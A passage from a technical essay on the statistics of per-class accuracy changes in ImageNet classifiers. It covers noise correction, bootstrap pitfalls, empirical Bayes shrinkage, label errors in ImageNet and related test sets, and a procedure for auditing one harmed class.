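The error grew partly because the groups became smaller, which made each group's accuracy noisier. Even when group size stays the same, summaries based on extremes grow with the number of groups, because having more groups makes a very lucky or unlucky one more likely. The table shows both effects for an intervention that changes no class, at a flip rate of 10%.

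| Summary of the class changes | True value | 10 classes of 50 images | 1,000 classes of 50 images | 1,000 classes of 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest, points | 0 | about 14 | about 30 | about 70 |
| Mean absolute deviation, points | 0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Variance, points squared | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

These errors distort comparisons. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a text classifier appears more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age groups, although the true spread is the same. Suppose the true class effects of an image intervention have a standard deviation of 4 points on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. At a flip rate of 10%, the measured changes would have a standard deviation of 6 points on ImageNet, with 50 images per class, and nearly 11 points on ImageNet-V2, with 10 images per class. A reader could wrongly conclude that the intervention acts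 less evenly on ImageNet-V2. Worst-class accuracy, another common summary, tends to look too low for the same reason.

### Subtracting the noise

Since the average noise variance can be estimated, it can also be removed:

$$\hat V_{\text{true}}=V_{\text{observed}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\hat\sigma_c^2 .$$

Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to William Cochran, who introduced it in 1954. It later became popular for measuring how much the results of separate studies differ. When the estimate is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

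With 1,000 classes of 50 images each and a flip rate of 10%, the flip formula gives a noise variance of 0.1/50, or 20 in squared percentage points. If the measured class changes have a variance of 36, the true variance is about 36 − 20 = 16, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 4 points instead of the observed 6. More than half of the variance in the bar chart is noise. The subtraction has to use variances; subtracting the standard deviations, 6 − 4.5, would give 1.5 points, which is far too low.

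With 1,000 classes, the variance estimate of 16 has a standard error of about 1.6, so the true standard deviation is probably between 3.6 and 4.4 points. With only ten such classes, the standard error would be about 17, too large to distinguish a true variance of 16 from zero.

The usual noise estimate for class accuracy, $p(1-p)/n$ with the measured accuracy as $p$, is too low for small classes, on average by 2% with 50 images and by 10% with ten. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias. For a change in class accuracy, the corresponding estimate is $(f_c-d_c^2)/(n_c-1)$, where $f_c$ is the share of the class's images that flipped and $d_c$ is the change as a fraction.

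This calculation removes only image-sampling noise. If the study compared a single pair of networks, the remaining 4 points include random variation from those two training runs. Splitting each class's images into halves provides a check without a noise formula. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the covariance between their class changes estimates the true variance. In the example, each half has 25 images and a noise variance of 40, so the changes in each half have a variance of 56, but the covariance between the halves is still 16. Using a separately trained pair of networks for each half also keeps random training variation out of the covariance.

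### Why the bootstrap adds noise a second time

An analyst who wants an interval for the spread might reach for the bootstrap, resampling the images of each class and recalculating the corrected variance each time. Lum and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were badly wrong. The measured results already contain the noise from the original choice of images, and each resampling adds about as much again. For a class with true accuracy $p$, the variance of a resampled accuracy $y^*$ is

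$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*)=\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}-\frac{p(1-p)}{n^2},$$

or nearly twice the noise variance of the original measurement. Subtracting the noise once therefore leaves about one helping of it behind. The double-corrected estimator subtracts the whole expression, with $y^*$ in place of $p$, averaged over the groups. In the image example, resampling raises the observed variance from 36 to about 56. One correction brings it down to 36, and the double correction to about 16.

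Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups and 5,000 simulated people. In some simulations the model had 80% accuracy for every group, and in others its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance over 1,000 repetitions.

| Simulation | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
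|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When every group has the same true accuracy, the true variance between groups is zero. The uncorrected variance estimate is positive whenever any two groups' measured accuracies differ, so its interval almost always excludes zero. The double-corrected intervals contain zero more than 95% of the time in this case, because negative estimates are set to zero and an interval can then exclude zero only by lying entirely above it.

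The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues used the Adult Income dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a set of decision trees on 70% of the records and reached 87.3% accuracy on the rest. They then compared the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model identifies, across five racial groups and eight age groups. White people made up 86% of the test records, while the group labelled American Indian and Eskimo made up 0.9%, or about 130 people. The oldest age group made up 0.1%, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count towards its true positive rate.

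The uncorrected intervals for the variance of the true positive rate excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The model may still treat the groups unequally, since a large disadvantage for a group of 15 people could easily go undetected.

### Shrinking the class estimates

The same two variances also give a better estimate for each class. Let $m$ be the average change across classes and $\tau^2$ the true variance around it. A shrunken estimate keeps a fraction $w$ of the class's measured distance from the average:

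$$\hat\delta_c=m+w\,(y_c-m).$$

The expected squared error of this estimate is $(1-w)^2\tau^2+w^2\sigma_c^2$. The first term is the cost of discarding part of the real effect, and the second is the noise that remains. The error is smallest when

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_c^2}.$$

Statisticians call this empirical Bayes estimation because they estimate $m$ and $\tau^2$ from the data instead of from earlier knowledge. In the table, the average change is zero, the true variance is 16 and 10% of images flip. The intervals assume that the true effects follow a bell curve.

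| Images in the class | Measured gain | Noise variance | Fraction kept | Shrunken gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.14 | 2.8 | −4.5 to 10.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 20 | 0.44 | 6.2 | 0.4 to 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 | 0.94 | 6.6 | 4.7 to 8.5 |

Shrinkage reverses the ranking. The ten-image class had the largest measured gain but now comes last, because a net gain of two images is weak evidence. In the standard ImageNet validation set, every class has 50 images, and shrinkage with a common noise variance leaves the order unchanged. The largest gains shrink to less than half their measured size.

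The noise variance in these weights should come from the flip rate of the whole test set. Otherwise, a ten-image class with no flips would seem to have no noise, and its change of zero would get no shrinkage. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) likewise pool the variance over all groups and divide it by each group's size. They also found that an older formula, which shrinks every group by the same fraction, often did worse with few samples than giving all groups the overall average.

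Shrinkage became a practical method largely through a baseball example. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, shrinking the separate averages lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied shrinkage to the batting averages of 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. After converting the averages to a scale that equalises the noise, they kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the group average. They then compared the estimates with the players' results over the rest of the season. The raw averages had 3.5 times the total squared error of the shrunken estimates, which were more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

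Their second example had unequal sample sizes, as ImageNet-A does. Researchers had tested 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age mix, but that measurement was very noisy. Efron and Morris estimated the city's true excess at 3.5%, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The second-place city had about an eighth as much noise, so its excess fell only from 21% to 19% and it moved into first place.

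### Recent work on many small groups

The method has returned because AI developers now want separate scores for many kinds of task and user. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested it on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They had answers to every question from phi-4, a Microsoft language model, so they knew its true accuracy on each type. They then tried to estimate those accuracies from a sample of a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type.

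The raw accuracies had a typical error of 8.2 points. Shrinking them towards a common average barely helped, probably because the question types differ so much in difficulty that the average is a poor guess for most of them. Kawano and colleagues reduced the error to 5.9 points by adding the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and pooling information across related question types. The 95% intervals for the various methods contained the true accuracy in 93 to 95% of cases.

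Simple shrinkage should do better for class changes, because their true spread is often small compared with the noise. In the example above, it lowers the typical error from 4.5 points to 3.0 for a 50-image class and from 10 points to 3.7 for a ten-image class. An analyst could improve the estimates further by predicting each class's change from its accuracy before the intervention and shrinking towards that prediction. Li and Ignatiadis (2025) take a related approach in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, shrinking estimates towards a machine-learning model's predictions, for example when estimating the share of spiral galaxies in each of many parts of the sky.

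The method is somewhat less reliable for very small classes. Kawano and colleagues note that the bell-curve approximation for the noise is worst in the smallest groups, whose estimates also depend most on the other groups. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this approximation by modelling the number of correct answers. Some evidence for shrinkage also comes from medicine, where researchers estimate a drug's effect in 10 to 30 groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that results from identical late-stage trials suggest shrunken estimates can predict better than standard ones.

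### The objection: a badly harmed class can disappear

Shrinkage lowers the total error, but it can greatly increase the error for an unusual class. Efron and Morris warn that with $k$ quantities, the expected squared error for a single one can be up to $k/4$ times that of its raw average. They included Roberto Clemente in the baseball data to test this. He had batted .400 in his first 45 attempts and was already known as an exceptional hitter. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, but he batted .346 for the rest of the season.

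A small class that an intervention seriously harms is in the same position as Clemente. Suppose the intervention really lowers accuracy on that class by 20 points, while the other classes vary as in the example.

| Images in the class | Average measured change | Average shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −2.8 |
| 50 | −20 | −8.9 |
| 250 | −20 | −16.0 |
| 1,000 | −20 | −18.8 |

With only ten images, the formula estimates a severe loss as a trivial one. It attributes most of the measured loss to chance, because a true loss of 20 points is very unlikely under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points.

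Small samples are overrepresented among the extremes in maps of raw rates, and Gelman and Price show that shrinking the estimates causes the opposite error. In their radon example, a county with one measured home has a 2.4% chance of appearing among the highest shrunken estimates, compared with 13% for the county with 261 homes. A list of every class with a shrunken estimated loss of more than 6 points would have a similar problem. About 7% of classes in the classification example really lose that much, but a 1,000-image class needs a measured loss of about 6.4 points to be listed, while a ten-image class needs a net loss of five images, or 50 points.

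Shrinkage can turn an apparent loss into an estimated gain. The breastplate class appeared to lose 18 points on ImageNet-A, one of the two largest losses in the test set. If the true class effects had a standard deviation of 4 points around ViT-B's average gain of 8.1, the shrunken estimate for breastplate would be a gain of about 4 points. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the estimate would be a loss of about 3.

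The usual alternatives to shrinkage also hide small classes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts tend to leave out very small groups or merge them into a category like "other". Shrinkage at least keeps a separate estimate for each class, and several methods can make that estimate less misleading.

An analyst can shrink each class's estimated effect towards the average of a group of classes likely to react similarly, such as animals usually photographed on grass, instead of towards the average of all classes. Each group needs enough members to estimate its average and spread, and the analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results. The benefit may be modest. In a third example, Efron and Morris estimated 17 error rates of a statistical test. Shrinkage cut the total error from 18.9 to 10.2,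 and shrinking two groups separately cut it only slightly further, to 9.9.

Results for the same class on other test sets may be more informative. Khodak and colleagues studied customers who each evaluate the same AI model on their own data. Combining the customers' results improved the estimates for each customer, even when only one other customer took part. A similar calculation for breastplate would include its result on ImageNet-V2, where it was also one of the two most harmed classes, and this would make chance a less likely explanation for its loss.

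Another option is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Efron and Morris tried a cap of 0.68 standard errors, which raised Clemente's estimate to .351, close to his actual .346. The cap worsened the estimate for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and went on to bat .316. Shrinkage alone had raised his estimate to .244, but the cap held it at .218. The same cap would give a ten-image class with a measured loss of 20 points an estimate of about −13 points, even if the class had lost those two images by chance.

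Whatever the method, the report should print the raw counts beside the shrunken estimate. An entry for breastplate might list 11 images, two losses, no gains, a measured change of −18, a shrunken estimate of +4 and an interval from −3 to +11. This shows that the estimated gain comes almost entirely from other classes. The interval also depends on those classes, so it can miss the true effect for an exceptional class. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, avoid this problem by using other tasks only to learn how automatic scores relate to human labels. They then correct each task's estimate with its own human labels, which keeps its interval valid even if the tasks have little in common.

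Only more images of a class can settle whether the intervention harmed it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) argues that random testing rarely detects harm to small groups, and that audits should direct more of their tests to them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models by ending tests on groups whose results are already precise and putting the remaining effort into the most uncertain ones. When choosing which image classes to collect more images for, uncertainty should count for more than the shrunken estimate, because a harmed class with ten images may have an estimate near zero. Increasing that class from 10 to 250 images cuts the noise variance from 100 to 4, so the shrunken estimate keeps 80% of the measured change instead of 14%.

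## Checking the labels and tracing the lost images

More test images help only if their labels are right. Class accuracy measures how often the model's answers match the labels, so it can fall when the model switches to another name that fits the picture just as well. To tell such a switch from a real error, someone has to look at the photographs where the model's answer no longer matches the label. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for random-crop augmentation, where new labels considerably changed the list of harmed classes.

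### What random crops do to single classes

During training, the program cuts a random rectangle out of each picture, resizes it to a fixed size and gives it to the network with the picture's original label. It cuts a new rectangle each time the picture comes up. To choose one, it draws a scale $s$ between a lower bound and 100%, and an aspect ratio $r$ between 3/4 and 4/3. From a picture of height $h$ and width $w$ it then cuts a piece measuring

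$$\sqrt{s\,h\,w\,r}\;\times\;\sqrt{s\,h\,w/r} .$$

The area of the crop is $s$ times that of the picture, whatever $r$ is. The lower bound on $s$ sets the strength of the augmentation. With a lower bound of 100%, there is practically no cropping. At the usual setting of 8%, the average crop keeps 54% of the picture, and about a quarter keep less than 30%.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with lower bounds on crop area from 100% down to 8%, using 20 networks for each setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops became smaller, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". Each drop equals 11 of the 50 test photographs in the class. Run-to-run noise cannot explain these losses. If the accuracy of a typical class varies by 3.7 points between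 runs, as estimated from Jordan's networks, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

One explanation is that a small crop may no longer show the object. To check this, Balestriero and colleagues tested six trained networks on smaller and smaller crops of the test images. On average, the networks began to fail when a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. But they still recognised some classes from 8% of the picture, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The classes that needed larger crops were largely the same for all six networks. A class that is recognisable only in large crops therefore has fewer usable training examples than its number of photographs suggests.

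Lost objects cannot be the whole explanation. Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout, which do not alter the images, also raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

The effects also carried over to another dataset. The researchers froze networks they had trained on ImageNet with different crop settings, then trained a new final layer to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used random crops. Chance has probably exaggerated this drop, because the example was picked from 10,000 classes.

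### How many classes cropping harms

Balestriero and colleagues also tested every class for harm, using a one-sided Welch t-test on accuracy across training runs. The null hypothesis is that random crops raise the class's accuracy, so rejecting it means the class did worse with crops than without. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 1,000 classes and adds the count expected by chance if the regulariser had no effect on any class.

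| Network and regulariser | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, no class affected | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, random crops | 59 | 45 | 26 |
| ViT, random crops | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, random crops | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, weight decay | 394 | 303 | 153 |
| DenseNet-121, weight decay | 338 | 171 | 33 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, weight decay | 855 | 788 | 639 |

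At 95% confidence, the test flags 45 classes for ResNet-50 with random crops, slightly fewer than the 50 expected by chance if no class's true accuracy changed. Some of the 45 may still be real losses, because the false-alarm rate is 5% only for classes whose true accuracy stays the same. A class that truly improves is flagged only if random variation outweighs the gain by enough to look like a loss. With 20 runs on each side, a class that truly gains 2 points has less than one chance in a thousand of being flagged.

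The expected number of false alarms therefore depends on how many classes improve. If cropping left 100 classes unchanged and raised the other 900 by at least 2 points, only about five would be flagged by chance. ConvNeXt-tiny had only one flagged class, compared with the 50 expected if nothing had changed, so nearly all of its classes must have improved.

The results at 99% confidence are easier to interpret. Chance would flag at most about 10 classes on average, and ResNet-50 has 26 flagged, so at least 16 or so are probably real. The count also falls only from 59 to 26 as the test becomes stricter, whereas false alarms alone would fall tenfold. The study's preprint, which gave 44 and 21 classes at the two stricter levels, also fits this interpretation. The preprint's formula for $t$ has a minus sign between the two variances and does not divide them by the number of runs. This is presumably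 a misprint, since the formula would often require the square root of a negative number.

The weight decay counts are based on raw accuracy, whereas Hooker and colleagues first subtracted the overall change. When 788 of 1,000 classes decline, as with ConvNeXt-tiny, average accuracy has almost certainly fallen too, so the count is not evidence that weight decay treats classes unequally. Because the test detects only declines, it also misses classes that gain much less than the rest, an outcome Balestriero and colleagues consider equally harmful.

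These tests show only that the recipe lowers the score on a class's 50 test photographs, not that the new answers are wrong.

### The same networks with better labels

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) repeated the crop experiment, training ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten crop settings. They scored the networks once with the original labels and once with ReaL ("reassessed labels"), a multi-label annotation of the ImageNet validation set that Beyer and colleagues published in 2020. Beyer and colleagues had used large vision models to generate candidate labels for each image, which people then judged. Under ReaL, an answer is correct if it matches any of the accepted labels.

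They measured the loss of class $k$ as

$$\Delta a_k=\max_s a_k(s)-a_k(8\%),$$

the best accuracy the class reached at any setting minus its accuracy with the strongest crops. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. With ReaL, 37 did, and none lost more than 11. The 50 classes with the largest losses under the original labels fell by about 5 points on average, but the same 50 fell by only 1 point under ReaL. Barn spider, the most dramatic case, dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels as the crops became stronger. Under ReaL, its accuracy was highest with the strongest crops.

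Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the harm. This is convincing for the barn spider and academic gown classes, but two features of the comparison matter when judging the overall size of the harm.

The loss measure cannot be negative. It is zero for a class that does best with the strongest crops and positive for any other class, even if another setting came out ahead only by chance. For a typical class, an average over ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the highest of ten such averages is usually about 1.8 points above the true value. If crop strength made no difference to any class, the average loss would therefore be 1.8 points, and about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to lose more than 4. The real number of false losses must be lower, because stronger crops do help most classes, but some of the 83 losses are probably false. A simple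 remedy is to choose each class's best setting with half of the runs and measure its loss with the other half.

The comparison also follows the 50 classes that were worst under the original labels. Classes with confusing labels are especially likely both to be in that group and to recover when the labels improve. The supplement to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* lists the 50 worst classes under each set of labels, and only 17 are on both lists. The average of the printed losses, each measured from the class's own best setting, shows a smaller improvement than the drop from 5 points to 1.

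| Group of 50 classes | Mean loss, original labels | Mean loss, ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Worst under the original labels | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Worst under ReaL | | 5.1 |

Relabelling thus removed the apparent loss in many classes but revealed a larger one in others. Limousine, hair slide and miniature poodle lost 1 to 3 points under the original labels and 5 under ReaL, and the loss for tobacco shop grew from 8 points to 11. A loss can grow because the new labels also count some of the weak-crop networks' former errors as correct, which raises the accuracy from which the loss is measured.

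Relabelling removes less of the loss for another network, EfficientNet-B0. The 50 worst classes under the original labels lost 13 points on average, and the same classes still lost about 10 under ReaL. Run-to-run noise may be the reason. With a single run per setting, noise alone would make about 50 unaffected classes appear to lose more than 12 or 13 points, and better labels cannot remove that kind of loss.

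### Where the lost images go

When a class's accuracy falls, the model is mislabelling more of its images, often as a single other class. The confusion rate from class $k$ to class $l$ is the share of class $k$ images that the model labels $l$. When the model labels a frying pan as a wok, the image is a false negative for frying pan and a false positive for wok. Class accuracy reflects only false negatives, so a class can have high accuracy even when the model wrongly gives its label to images from similar classes, which lowers the accuracy of those classes.

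Kirichenko and colleagues use cars and wheels to explain how cropping can produce this. Some crops of car photographs show only a wheel, and the network is trained to label them "car" even though they look like typical pictures from the wheel class. The network then tends to answer "car" when shown a wheel, so accuracy on wheels falls. Leaving wheel photographs uncropped would not solve the problem, because the harmful crops come from car photographs.

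False positives show which classes the model assigns the images to. From the crop setting with the fewest false positives to the one with the strongest crops, the number of images wrongly labelled "stage" rose by 28 under the original labels and by 11 under ReaL. For purse, the increases were 23 and 15. For desktop computer, they were 15 and 1, so nearly all the extra images contained a desktop computer or something that annotators accepted as one.

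Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions using two measures, label overlap and similarity of meaning. Label overlap is the share of images with one class's ReaL label that also have the other's. They measured similarity of meaning by the distance between the two classes in WordNet, the word hierarchy that ImageNet's categories come from, and by using language-processing software to compare the class names.

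| Type of confusion | Share | Harmed class → new answer | Rise in confusion rate | Label overlap | Loss, original labels | Loss, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 53% | frying pan → Dutch oven | 6.0 | 0% | 6 | 4 |
| | | tobacco shop → bookshop | 6.8 | 0% | 8 | 11 |
| Co-occurring | 21% | academic gown → mortarboard | 18.4 | 72% | 13 | 1 |
| | | Windsor tie → suit | 7.2 | 61% | 11 | 7 |
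| Ambiguous | 16% | sunglass → sunglasses | 13.0 | 87% | 12 | 0 |
| | | screen → monitor | 3.2 | 87% | 9 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 10% | muzzle → sandal | 3.2 | 0% | 6 | 4 |

*Rises and losses in percentage points.*

In a fine-grained confusion, the two objects are similar but distinct, and the new answer is usually a real mistake. Co-occurring objects, such as a graduate's gown and cap, often appear in the same photograph. Ambiguous classes, such as sunglass and sunglasses or breastplate and cuirass, are two names for practically the same thing. A network can do better than chance on such a pair only by learning accidental differences in how the dataset's makers collected the images for each class. Unrelated classes, such as bath towel and pillow, only look alike.

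The shares are rough because they come from only 57 pairs of classes, six of them in the unrelated type. In each of those six, the confusion rate rose by 3.0 to 4.4 points, or about two photographs out of 50. The rises are measured from the lowest rate at any setting, so chance inflates them as it does the losses. The analysis leaves out all animal classes, including barn spider and Siberian husky, because their labels are known to be less reliable. ReaL also misses some acceptable labels, so some pairs may be assigned to the wrong type.

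The overlap between cropped classes also does not predict which class will gain. A crop of a graduation photograph may show only the cap under the label "academic gown", so Kirichenko and colleagues expect the network to answer "academic gown" for a cap alone. But in their measurements, networks with the strongest crops labeled more gowns "mortarboard", and labeled mortarboards "academic gown" up to 7 points less often, than with weaker crops.

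The number of training images may influence how strongly a class is affected. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected. If "most affected" means the 83 classes that appear on the two lists of 50, chance alone would give about 8%. When cropping makes two classes harder to tell apart, the smaller one may tend to lose accuracy, although the smaller classes could also differ in other ways.

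### Images whose labels change under pruning

Hooker and colleagues looked at single images instead of classes. For each image, they found the most common answer among their 30 ordinary networks and the most common answer among 30 pruned ones. They singled out the images where the two answers differed, which at 90% pruning were 5,136 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, or about 10%.

They then showed 85 people a balanced, shuffled sample of 1,230 images, some with changed answers and some without. The participants did not know which were which.

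| Participants' description | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image insufficient to confirm it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects, more than one label reasonable | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Requires a fine-grained distinction | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blurred, framed, black and white or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

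The pattern for pruning resembles the one for random crops. Similar classes and pictures with several objects account for most of the instability, and poor image quality accounts for none of it. Pruning never alters the training pictures, so overlapping crops cannot be the only cause of such confusions.

The study does not show that pruning harms these images in particular. The definition ignores the true label, so a changed answer may be a correction. The images were also hard for unpruned networks, which labelled about 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the others. When networks are nearly evenly split between two answers, the most common one can change by chance. At 30% pruning, it changed for 1,819 images, fewer than the 2,019 for the float16 networks, a count that probably reflects chance alone. A better control group would be images whose most common answer differs between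 two groups of ordinary networks. If participants described those images the same way, the results would be about difficult images in general rather than about pruning.

### ReImageNet

The most thorough check of the ImageNet labels so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues released in 2026. Seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set in groups of related classes, drew a box around each object and listed every ImageNet class that applied. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One third of the images needed more than one label, compared with 15% in ReaL, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class. An average class of 50 images has about six wrong labels, two of them on images that fit no class. A 5-point change in a class's accuracy corresponds to two or three images, so wrong labels alone could produce or hide it.

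Some labeling errors affect whole classes. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The class "ear" is officially defined as spikes of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn, which has its own class. When a model loses accuracy on such a class, its predictions may have moved closer to the ordinary meaning of the class name.

However, multi-label scoring accepts any object in the picture, so it can hide a model's failure to recognise a particular one. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" now has eight accepted labels, including desk, sweatshirt and window shade. A model that no longer recognises the mouse still scores a point if it predicts "desk". On the images with several labels, EVA-02 predicted an accepted label 91% of the time but the largest object only 59% of the time. Part of the recovery that Kirichenko and colleagues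 measured may have the same cause. When a network predicts "mortarboard" for a graduate in cap and gown, the prediction is correct under ReaL, even if the network has become worse at recognising gowns.

Volkov and colleagues therefore also cut out 38,628 regions, each containing exactly one annotated object and as much of its surroundings as possible. Scoring these regions restores a strict test with one right answer. This test would also be suitable for measuring class-by-class changes, but the estimates would be noisier because each class has fewer regions than images on average.

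The boxes and labels also have limits. The annotators were not animal experts, and suggestions from models may have influenced them. They recorded only objects that stand out at first sight, because including tiny background objects had made the labels depend on how hard each person looked.

The test sets that borrow ImageNet's classes also have label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many by running two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, and keeping the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer conflicts with the corrected labels in a few per cent of cases, which shows how often the two models are wrong together. On the other test sets, it conflicts with the existing labels more often. The researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels and multiply it by the number of images on which the models agree. For ImageNet-V2,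 the conflict rate is 11.15%, compared with 4.74% on ImageNet. The excess is 6.41 percentage points, and 6.41% of 6,801 images gives an estimate of 436 wrong labels.

| Test set | Conflicts on ImageNet, same classes | Conflicts on this set | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.6% | 14.8% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 3.0% | 5.0% | 456 | 1.5% |
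| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 5.3% | 9.0% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (animal photographs with misleading cues) | 2.0% | 4.8% | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, since the method cannot find wrong labels on images where the two models disagree. But the calculation also assumes that the models are wrong together no more often on the new images than on ImageNet. This is doubtful for sketches, and more so for ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, so the true number of wrong labels in these two sets could be lower than estimated. The estimates for ImageNet-V2 are more trustworthy, because its pictures resemble those of ImageNet.

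### Auditing one harmed class

Some test sets have no corrected labels, and even corrected labels cannot show whether a model's new answer is good enough for a given use. To find out what happened to one class, an analyst can check its images by hand in an afternoon.

1. Collect every image of the class on which the two models differ, gains as well as losses. With several runs per recipe, rank the images by the change in the share of runs that get them right. Add a sample of images that did not change.
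2. Look through the class and the classes that absorbed its images, and write down what each one really contains. The official names can mislead, as with "ear".
3. Ask at least two people to choose every class that fits each image from a shortlist, with "none" and "not sure" among the options. Hide the label, the models' answers and whether the image was a gain or a loss. If a model supplies suggestions, it should not be one of the two under comparison.
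4. Remove images that do not show the class. Recalculate the class change once with every acceptable answer counted as correct and once with only the class's own name counted.
5. Calculate the confusion rates in both directions between the harmed class and each class that absorbed its images, before and after the intervention.
6. Repeat the count for other training runs and for the null comparison.

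Checking only the losses would bias the result, because the analyst would find reasons to discount some of them and miss the equally doubtful gains.

The snowplow class from the opening example had 15 losses and 3 gains among 100 photographs, a change of −12 points with a p-value of 0.0075. Suppose the check finds no wrong labels among the images that did not change and gives the following result for the 18 that did.

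| What the photograph shows | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| No snowplow | 2 | 0 |
| A tractor with a plow, which one of the models called "tractor" | 5 | 1 |
| A snowplow, for which one of the models gave a plainly wrong answer | 8 | 2 |

Without the two mislabelled photographs, 98 remain. If "tractor" counts as correct for a tractor with a plow, there are 8 losses and 2 gains, a change of −6 points (p = 0.11). If only "snowplow" counts, there are 13 losses and 3 gains, a change of −10 points (p = 0.02). The smaller drop is relevant for a general photo catalogue. The larger drop is relevant for a city that uses the model to find snowplows on its cameras, because the city will miss the plows that the model now labels as tractors.

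If the new model called six of the eight plain errors "garbage truck", the analyst should also check the garbage truck images. If the old model called six of those "snowplow" and the new one gets them right, the intervention has only moved the border between the two classes. If the new model instead calls more garbage trucks "snowplow" than the old one did, it has become worse at telling the two classes apart.

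## What lists of gaining and losing classes show about the mechanism

Checking the images of one class shows what the model now gets wrong, but not how the intervention caused the change. Researchers often look for the cause in the list of classes that gained or lost the most accuracy. For example, if an intervention makes a model rely less on backgrounds, accuracy should fall for classes the model recognised by their backgrounds and rise for classes whose backgrounds misled it. A list that fits this prediction supports the explanation only to the extent that other explanations predict a different list.

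The relevance-map finetuning method has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation of the class changes | What the lists should look like |
|---|---|
| The model relies less on backgrounds | Classes recognised by their surroundings lose. Classes with small objects, where most of the picture is background, gain |
| Finetuning moved the borders between similar classes | Gains and losses come in pairs, with one class losing images to its neighbour |
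| Finetuning favoured the 500 classes it used | The other 500 classes lose images to them |
| Chance | Small classes fill both ends of the list, and new images give a different list |

### What Chefer and colleagues infer from their lists

Besides the large swings in classes with few test images, Chefer and colleagues describe two trends in their charts for ViT-B. Some classes with relatively small objects gain considerably, while classes whose objects sit in the background, or are easier to recognise in context, lose. Chefer and colleagues expected both trends from a method that suppresses backgrounds. They do not say which classes belong to each group or how many classes go against the trends.

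They then look at the two most harmed classes on ImageNet-A and on ImageNet-V2. To avoid picking convenient examples, they show the first three images in each class that the model labelled correctly before finetuning and incorrectly afterwards. Breastplate has only two such images on ImageNet-A.

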